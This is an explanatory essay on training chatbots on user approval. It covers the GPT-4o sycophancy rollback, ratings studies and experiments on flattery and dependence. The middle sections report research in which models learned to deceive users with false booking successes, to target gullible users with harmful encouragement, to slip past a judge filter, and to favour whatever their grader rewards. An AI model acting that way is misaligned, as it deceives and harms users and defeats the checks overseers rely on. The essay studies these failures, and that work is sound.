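So far, approval predicts wellbeing equally well (or badly) at every level, so the collapse that Goodhart described has not occurred. It appears when training changes how replies differ from each other. Selecting for approval does harm once *c* exceeds the variance of help divided by the variance of validation. An early model gives many wrong answers, so ratings mostly separate good replies from bad ones. Once nearly every reply is competent, much of the remaining difference may be in how much they flatter. If validation then has four times the variance of help, the threshold drops from 1 to 0.25, and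 a loop that has helped users for a year can start to harm them even though *c* has not changed.

People also differ in *c*. Suppose it is 0.2 for 95% of users and 3 for the other 5%, who might be prone to delusions. The average is 0.34, so selecting for approval raises average wellbeing. But at an approval of 2, most users gain 0.8 each, while the other 5% lose 2 each. For some people, *c* may be negative. For example, someone whose mother has just died probably needs comfort more than advice.

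### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the results.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares it with the old one. However, some expert testers who chatted with the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that these reports were too subjective to outweigh the other results.

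The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

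The thumbs ratings probably failed as a training signal. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the evidence doesn't establish that the ratings alone caused the episode.

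The A/B test failed for a related reason. It counted thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up tends to do well on a test that counts them, so the test was not an independent check. None of the offline tests tracked sycophancy before a launch.

The testers noticed a problem even though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. They may have had an advantage over users, since it is easier to notice that a reply is too agreeable when the problem it addresses is someone else's. User feedback also helped after the launch, and OpenAI lists it among the things it was monitoring over the weekend when it recognized the problem. The company does not separate ratings from written complaints, which are more informative.

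OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future. That weighting would help only if people eventually notice what went wrong.

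### What Claude's users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from real conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's theory about being followed, judging whether a boyfriend is a bad person, or writing a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

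Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least moderate potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

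To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| At least moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
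| Signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with regret | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that was not their own, often with regret | Well below average |

Timing probably explains much of why people approve of responses that do not help them. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they had regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". They might have rated the draft highly before sending it and poorly afterwards, so collecting ratings later should catch more of these cases.

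But false beliefs are different, because most of the users who had adopted one still held it and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Collecting their ratings later will not turn a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down unless something outside the chat changes their minds. If OpenAI's long-term measure still measures satisfaction, it would miss these cases too.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, another name for the reward model described earlier, would favour disempowering replies. They created 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best answers from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed about the same as it had more answers to choose from, which suggests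 that it neither favoured nor discouraged them.

This is better than you would expect from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. But training with this preference model would not reduce such replies either, so a company that wants fewer of them has to add a signal that penalizes them.

There are several reasons for caution about the ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who rate conversations may not resemble those who don't. The pattern held in every subject area, so a preference for personal conversations over technical ones doesn't fully explain it, but users may have liked something else about these conversations, such as their warmth. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people may want to defer to somebody, which is not always bad for them. The classifiers make mistakes, and the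 one in the preference-model test sometimes labeled replies with the same advice differently depending on whether they added a phrase like "but you know best".

### What agreement does in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots agree with users before testing the effects of that agreement experimentally. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less agreeable.

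The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | People | Felt more in the right, with a sycophantic reply | Less willing to repair the relationship |
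|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

Neither the style of the reply nor the label significantly affected these two outcomes. Telling people that advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

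Participants still preferred the sycophantic chatbot. According to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to this stated willingness to return, which is much weaker than the dependence some users describe.

An experiment that varies validation while holding help constant comes close to measuring *c*. In the live chats, sycophancy raised rated quality by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49. If wellbeing depended only on repairing the relationship, and a point meant the same on both scales, *c* would be about 1.1. Neither assumption is safe. Some relationships are better left unrepaired, and the study measured people's intentions, not whether they apologized.

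In the imagined conflicts, participants who did not get a supportive reply got one that said they were wrong, so part of the difference may come from being corrected. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a neutral chatbot for comparison, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one. That suggests some of the harm Cheng and colleagues found comes from not being criticized, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

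Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment on sycophancy so far. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

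People who used the sycophantic version of the chatbot felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. They spent just as much time with others. Their comparison of the chatbot with other people seems to have changed, since they now felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

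Under the worked model, *c* is above zero for satisfaction with other people, but it may be near zero for mood over the three weeks, because emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three chatbots. The drop in satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, which is where flattery should do the most damage.

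When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Flattery may therefore affect ratings less when users are asked "Was this useful?" than when they are asked "Did you like this?", though nobody seems to have tested this for training.

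### Advice and companionship after several weeks

Acting on a reply also seems like stronger evidence of its value than giving it a thumbs-up. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The study, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included 2,302 people chosen to be representative of the British population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

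Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% had. But the advice group's wellbeing, measured by combining ten questionnaires, was no better than that of the people who had chatted about hobbies. It had been slightly worse right after the conversation, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

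People who followed the advice believed it had made them feel better, rating its effect about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not follow it. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, where 59.5% had followed some suggestion. A company that surveyed only its advice-seekers would have found satisfied people who had acted on the advice, and could easily have concluded that personal advice was improving their lives.

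However, this does not show that the advice was useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. One 20-minute chat is also a small part of three weeks, and good career advice might take a year to help. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies that 22 people would otherwise have seen.

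Longer use raises the question of dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or the user's choice).

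People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so someone whose month was going badly might have talked to the chatbot more and also become lonelier. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but the season could explain both changes because there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use ChatGPT as heavily as Allan Brooks did.

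In the randomized comparisons, people spent 42% longer with the expressive voice than with text, yet at equal amounts of use they were less lonely and less dependent. The equal-use comparison is imperfect because the voice itself affected how long people talked, but it suggests that a format that holds people's attention isn't necessarily bad for them. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics of their choice, but also less dependent. A single wellbeing score would have hidden these opposite effects.

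Approval can also change because people get used to a chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for one group, had a summary of survey answers for another, and had no information about the third. Changes in how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot came more from repeated use than from personalization. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people felt better understood as the weeks passed, even by the neutral chatbot, which had no memory of them. If a chatbot's ratings rise over a month, the company should check whether the replies have improved or users have just become more familiar with the chatbot.

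Akbulut and colleagues also read transcripts during a two-day pilot and noticed that their chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional. They rewrote its instructions before the main study. Testers at OpenAI had similarly sensed a problem by chatting with the company's model.

### The case for listening to ratings

Companies should not ignore ratings. After the April episode, OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified were about software development, where people can run the code and see whether it works. In the worked model, *v* hardly varies in such conversations, and approval is a good measure of help.

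Approval and benefit can also go together in personal conversations. In the British trial, people whose chatbot knew something about them followed its advice slightly more often than the others (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported slightly higher wellbeing weeks later. Not everybody wants flattery, either. When choosing between three styles, 45.4% preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

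Anyone who overrides users' ratings also needs another standard. Clinicians' judgment is an obvious choice, but the clinicians who assessed OpenAI's replies about mental health often disagreed with one another. A user who calls a reply cold or useless may know something about their own life that a clinician reading the transcript does not.

A company can keep the useful part of approval if it has a separate measure of validation. In the worked model, subtracting *v* from approval leaves *h*, so selecting for the difference raises expected wellbeing whatever the value of *c*. The company would need a reasonable detector for flattery but would not have to know how harmful flattery is. But the company would also stop rewarding comfort for the grieving user who needs it. The detector is also a proxy, so training hard against it could produce flattery it misses.

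OpenAI drew complaints when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and retired GPT-4o, a model people liked, along with several others from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in a discussion between users and OpenAI's team the next day. Some people had lost a model that had served them as a therapist, friend or romantic partner, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-4o's return on August 12 (*OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, SiliconANGLE, 2025). VentureBeat adds that it came back for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

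Defenders of ratings can fairly point out that these people had chosen GPT-4o, relied on it and lost it overnight. Whatever the model's faults, losing it harmed them, and a test of individual replies would never have measured that harm. But people can miss something because it was good for them or because they had become dependent on it, and the complaints fit both explanations. Many of the people whose delusional conversations Mehta and colleagues analysed had mainly used GPT-4o. Those who complained were also not a random sample of its users, and some may have objected more to GPT-5 or the lack of warning than to losing GPT-4o.

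OpenAI could have learned much more by withdrawing GPT-4o from users in stages and in random order, reversing the staggered rollout described earlier. It could then have asked people who had just lost the model and people who still had it about their mood, sleep and contact with friends. If those who lost it were upset for a week and then saw more of their friends, dependence would plausibly explain their distress. If they were still worse off two months later, the model had probably been giving them something its replacement did not.

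## When a system raises its score by changing the person

A rating can mislead a company even if the user never changes. A chatbot can also raise its score by changing the user, which is harder to correct.

Suppose a company scores its safety layer on how few messages about distress each user sends. One user has ten bad evenings a month and mentions 80% of them, so the company counts eight messages. The count would fall to four if the user had five bad evenings and still mentioned 80% of them, or if the user still had ten but mentioned only 40%.

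| | Bad evenings | Share the user mentions | Messages counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| The layer relieves distress | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| The layer teaches the user to keep quiet | 10 | 40% | 4 |

In the last row, the user may have stopped mentioning bad evenings because every mention brings a crisis banner and a stiff, scripted reply. If the company keeps whichever version of the layer gives the lowest count, it could, without anyone intending it, end up with one that quiets users instead of one that helps them feel better. Getting users to stop mentioning distress may be easier than relieving it.

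If users never changed, the company could correct for what they leave out. A survey might show that they mention 80% of their bad evenings, so the company would divide its count by 0.8. But after the layer has taught a user to keep quiet, the user might have ten bad evenings and mention only four, and the correction would give five. A better classifier would not help, because it would still count four messages.

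### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an early demonstration of what training on users' reactions can do. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama model. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model held the next round of conversations.

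| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Report a false success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A conversation after which they did it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
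| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model.

Only some of these cases involve changing the person. In the political setting, users already wanted agreement and the model learned to supply it, so the rating was a poor measure. In the booking setting, the model gave users a false belief, which led them to rate it well. In the advice setting, the model changed what users did, and their ratings depended on those actions. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its simulated users had a good experience after choosing the harmful action.

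Williams and colleagues first ran the therapy-like setting with simulated users who all rewarded harmful replies, then repeated it with only a minority who did. Each user had a short background, which suggested that the minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while giving everyone else sensible advice. The same happened when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

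Harm aimed at so few people is hard to notice. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the 2%. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored the same as before the training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like setting, but it improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

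Another language model then judged each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the judge stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. In the therapy-like and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

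### What the simulation can establish

No real person took part in these experiments. Repeatedly retraining a model on real people in these settings would be expensive and might be unethical, but a language model told to play a gullible user may reward bad advice far more consistently than a gullible person would. Williams and colleagues respond that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers.

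The reply supports the claim that a model can learn to single out vulnerable users well, but it does not show how often this happens. Real users rarely rate anything, and a few inconsistent ratings from 2% of them might be too weak a signal for a model to learn from.

Later evidence from real products supports parts of the argument. The ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some users reward replies that may harm them, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Neither case shows that a deployed chatbot learned to treat a vulnerable minority differently.

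### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only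 by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted users with the leadership instead, so the trend was not just a general increase in responsiveness to documents.

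This experiment used automated graders of code, so it does not show that chatbots learn to manipulate people. Released models also go through safety training, which these versions had not. But Højmark and colleagues count monitors of deployed models as graders, which would include a safety layer's distress detector. If a company trains its chatbot to set off fewer alarms, the chatbot may learn what triggers the detector without behaving any better in situations the detector misses. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may likewise change only a model's beliefs about what gets rewarded. They cite earlier work in which safety training generalized less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

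### A recommender as a controller of opinions

Control engineers have worked out some of the mathematics of how recommender systems influence people too. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) describe a social network with one extra member, the recommender, whose opinion can reach everyone. In their model, users are more likely to engage with content close to their own views and stay partly attached to their first opinion.

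A person's attachment to their original opinion limits how far a recommender can move them. Suppose a person's next opinion is 20% their original opinion, 40% their current one and 40% whatever the system shows them. If the system keeps showing the same position, the person ends up two thirds of the way from their original opinion to that position. Sprenger and colleagues derive such limits for whole networks, and they simulate a case in which maximizing engagement shifts opinions drastically.

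A designer could penalize the system for changing people. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) study a recommender that is rewarded for engagement and penalized for extreme opinions, for strong recommendations, and for moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold. They ask how large the engagement reward can be before these penalties stop working.

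A version with one person and one topic shows the answer:

dx/dt = −*x* + *u*

cost = ∫ (*x*² + *u*² − 2*w* · *x* · *u*) dt

Here *x* is how far the person's opinion has shifted from its baseline, and *u* is the position of the recommended content, measured from the same baseline. The first line describes the person's opinion drifting towards what they see. In the cost, *x*² penalizes the shift and *u*² penalizes content far from the baseline. The last term, weighted by *w*, rewards content on the same side as the person's current opinion, as a proxy for engagement. The system chooses *u* to minimize the total cost.

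Suppose the system always shows content at a fixed multiple of the current shift, *u* = *kx*. The shift then decays at the rate *r* = 1 − *k*, and the total of *x*² over time is *x*₀²/(2*r*), where *x*₀ is the shift at the start. Putting this into the cost gives

cost = ½ *x*₀² × [ (2 − 2*w*)/*r* + *r* − (2 − 2*w*) ]

A slow return makes the first term in the brackets large, and a fast return makes the second large. The lowest cost is where they are equal, at

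*r* = √(2 − 2*w*)

Standard control theory confirms that more complicated rules do no better when *w* is below 1. Times in the table are in months.

| Weight on engagement (*w*) | Content the system shows | Rate of return to baseline | Months for a shift to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41*x* | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 (the baseline) | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.55*x* | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.8*x* | 0.2 | 3.5 |
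| 1 | *x* | 0 | Never |

When the weight on engagement, *w*, is 0, the system shows content from the other side of the baseline to bring the person back faster. At *w* = 0.5, it shows baseline content and the person returns to it on their own. As *w* approaches 1, it shows content that nearly matches the shifted opinion, so the shift lasts much longer. At *w* = 1, the system does best by matching the person's opinion, and any shift becomes permanent.

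When *w* is above 1, there is no best rule. The system could move someone to any position *c* and keep showing content at *c*, for a score of (2 − 2*w*)*c*² a month. At *w* = 1.1, that is −0.2 a month for a shift of 1 and −20 for a shift of 10. Since lower is better, the system can always improve its score by moving the person further or holding them there longer. It gains by moving even someone who starts at the baseline, whom it would leave there if *w* were below 1.

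For cases like this one, Mariano and Frasca require the square of the engagement weight to be less than four times the product of the penalties on shifts and on strong content. Here that means (2*w*)² < 4, or *w* < 1. Doubling the penalty on shifts raises the limit on *w* to about 1.41.

As with the two-line model of conviction, staying just below the limit offers only partial protection. If the system follows the same rules, a steady outside push that would shift the person by one point at *w* = 0.5 shifts them by five at *w* = 0.98. In the model by Sprenger and colleagues, the person stays attached to an original opinion. Above the limit, that attachment would eventually stop the shift from growing, possibly far from where the person began.

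A July 2026 sequel, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca), examines what happens when the penalties are too weak. In some cases, an optimal rule exists but opinions still grow without limit. In one of these, the terms of the cost function cancel out for the growing opinions, so their growth adds nothing to it.

In another case, no rule can reach the best possible score. The person is strongly attached to their baseline, so keeping them away from it takes content almost three times as extreme as their current opinion. If the system lets them return at a rate ε, the cost is (−1 + ε/2)*x*₀², so a slower return always lowers the cost, which approaches −*x*₀² as ε shrinks. But if the person never returns, the cost is zero, which is worse. A company that kept tuning such a system would keep finding small improvements, each of which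 held people away from their baseline for longer.

Mariano and Frasca therefore want designers to treat the condition on the weights as a guardrail. Their next paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), designs recommenders only within the safe range. All three papers assume that the platform knows everyone's opinions and how people influence each other. Nobody knows what *w* would be for a real recommender, let alone a chatbot, so a company could not use the threshold of 1. The useful result is that a penalty on changing people can be too small to matter.

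### Penalizing shifts from a baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure such changes before launching a system. They train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. They call the shifts under random recommendations "natural" and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender.

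They tested this on simulated users. Some of the preferences the users could have made their choices more predictable, which made the users easier to satisfy. The table gives the value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | By their preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By their "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
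| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender satisfied its users best, but only because it had changed what they wanted. Its recommendations were worthless by the preferences users started with. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, though less, so optimizing only for immediate engagement does not solve the problem.

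The penalized recommender was bound to do well in the last two columns, because its training rewarded those two scores. Estimating the scores from logs is a harder test. Carroll and colleagues added up the three scores and compared the total their learned model predicted with the true total. For recommenders trained in the learned simulation, the model predicted 15.15 for a penalized one, whose true total was 15.52, and 7.17 for an unpenalized one, whose true total was 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the total for the unpenalized recommender, which manipulated users.

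A chatbot's designer would have to choose the baseline, and neither of these fits well. Random recommendations at least show people a range of films or articles, but random replies to someone in distress don't represent a natural course of events. If the baseline is the user's initial state, recovery counts as a shift, so a layer that reduced the user's bad evenings from ten a month to five would be penalized.

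A forecast of how the user would do without the chatbot is a better baseline, but it has a similar problem. Suppose the bad evenings would fall from ten to eight by themselves. A layer that reduces them to five and one that raises them to eleven are both three away from the forecast, so a penalty on distance penalizes both equally. The designer could penalize only changes for the worse, but would then have to define "worse", which the method was meant to avoid. Defining it may be easy for bad evenings but much harder for political opinions or a decision to leave a religion after weeks of discussion.

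Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will penalize some harmless systems and that nobody should want a recommender that tries to keep preferences fixed. They also suggest treating large shifts as a reason to investigate. That seems better for a chatbot, because a reviewer can see that someone has recovered and take no action, whereas a penalty in training would discourage the recovery.

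### Giving no credit for gains made through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes a different approach, in which the system may change people but gets no reward for doing so. The paper calls part of the world, such as a person's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

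Their simplest illustration involves a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every reward as if the person were still standing there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If the robot knocks the person in by accident, it goes on to take the short path, since it only ignores gains that it could bring about itself. (It has no instruction to rescue anyone.)

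In the distress example, the result depends on what the designer treats as delicate. If only the user's willingness to mention distress is delicate, the company scores each layer as if the user still mentioned 80% of bad evenings. The layer that relieved distress then scores four messages and the layer that taught the user to stay silent scores eight, which is the ranking the company wants. If the user's whole emotional state is delicate, both layers score eight, and relieving distress earns no credit.

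Treating only willingness as delicate has drawbacks. A shy user who used to mention 20% of bad evenings might come to trust the chatbot and mention 80%, which could be good for them. Another user might mention fewer because they now talk to their sister. Unlike a penalty, the method would not lower the layer's score for either change, but it would not reward the layer for encouraging them either. For an app meant to help people change, such as a tutor or a programme for giving up smoking, ignoring gains made through changes in the person would remove most of the system's objective.

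The calculation also requires knowing how willing the user would have been to mention distress under some default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set that baseline: simulate a default system that the designer trusts, assume a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze the state at its current value. Experiments alone are not enough once effects spread over several steps. A randomized trial can show that a layer halved the number of messages, but working out how much of the fall came from reduced distress and how much from users being less willing to mention it requires further assumptions.

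Removing the incentive does not prevent accidental change either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if unintended influence is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability (a different property from the stability of a feedback loop). A crisis banner that makes people go quiet lacks this property, because it would put them off even if nobody rewarded the silence.

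### Keeping safety signals out of training

A company could also use its distress detector to decide when to step in, but never train the chatbot to lower the detector's count. Training would then put no direct pressure on the chatbot to silence users or avoid phrases that trigger an alarm, and the count would remain a more independent check on the product.

The closest evidence comes from the filtering experiments by Williams and colleagues, which used the judge's verdicts to select the training data. This rewarded any harmful behaviour the judge missed, and in the booking setting the model learned such behaviour. A second judge that had no part in training might have detected that users were suddenly giving up on their trips. But some filters did reduce harm, and OpenAI's retraining on clinicians' judgements improved its replies, so keeping every safety signal out of training would also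 give up such gains.

Even when a crisis detector's output is kept out of a chatbot's training data, the detector can still affect training through user ratings. Suppose people dislike crisis banners and give lower ratings to conversations that contain one. A chatbot trained on those ratings could learn to steer people away from subjects that trigger a banner. To prevent this, the company would have to leave conversations with banners out of its ratings data, which would exclude many of its most distressed users.

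Developers can reintroduce the pressure when they choose which version to launch. If they test ten equally good versions and keep the one with the fewest distress messages, it will look better than it is, on average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the random variation between versions. This exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but a check still loses some of its independence each time developers use it to choose a version.

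This remedy needs no baseline for the person and does not stop the user from recovering or learning. But it does limit what the system can learn. If asking "Have you told anyone else?" reliably helps people, a chatbot that never trains on distress signals has to learn this from another source, such as clinicians or a randomized trial.

A company could train on some of its measurements and reserve others for checking the result. The reserved ones should include something that the chatbot has little power to influence. In the example, the company could survey randomly chosen users each month about how many bad evenings they had. If they answered honestly, the average would be about five for the layer that relieves distress and ten for the layer that teaches users not to mention it. Users who have learned not to mention distress to the chatbot may not mention it in a survey inside the same app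 either, so it would be better for an outside organization to run the survey.

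## Who chooses the target, and with what consent

Even if a company counts a user's bad evenings honestly, it is assuming that having fewer of them is the right target. Hardly anyone disputes the target when the user is in immediate danger. The rest of the time, the company is choosing a goal for someone else's life, and it has to read their private messages to pursue it.

### Three targets for a grieving user

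A feedback loop could target how the person feels, what they would endorse on reflection, or how well they function in areas such as sleep, work and contact with other people. These targets often coincide. For example, someone who recovers from severe depression usually feels better, functions better and is glad of the change.

They differ for Ruth, an invented user whose husband died five months ago. She spends an hour every night telling a chatbot about him, which comforts her. She has stopped going to her choir and often ignores her sister's calls.

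- **How she feels.** The chatbot should carry on as it is. The hour reliably soothes her, while any mention of the choir makes her tense.
- **How well she functions.** The chatbot should gradually shorten the hour and encourage her to ring her sister and go back to the choir, even if she feels worse for some weeks.
- **What she would endorse on reflection.** On a calm afternoon, Ruth says that she wants to write down her husband's stories for their grandchildren, and that the choir can wait a year. The chatbot should help her write, although this makes her cry some nights and keeps her at home.

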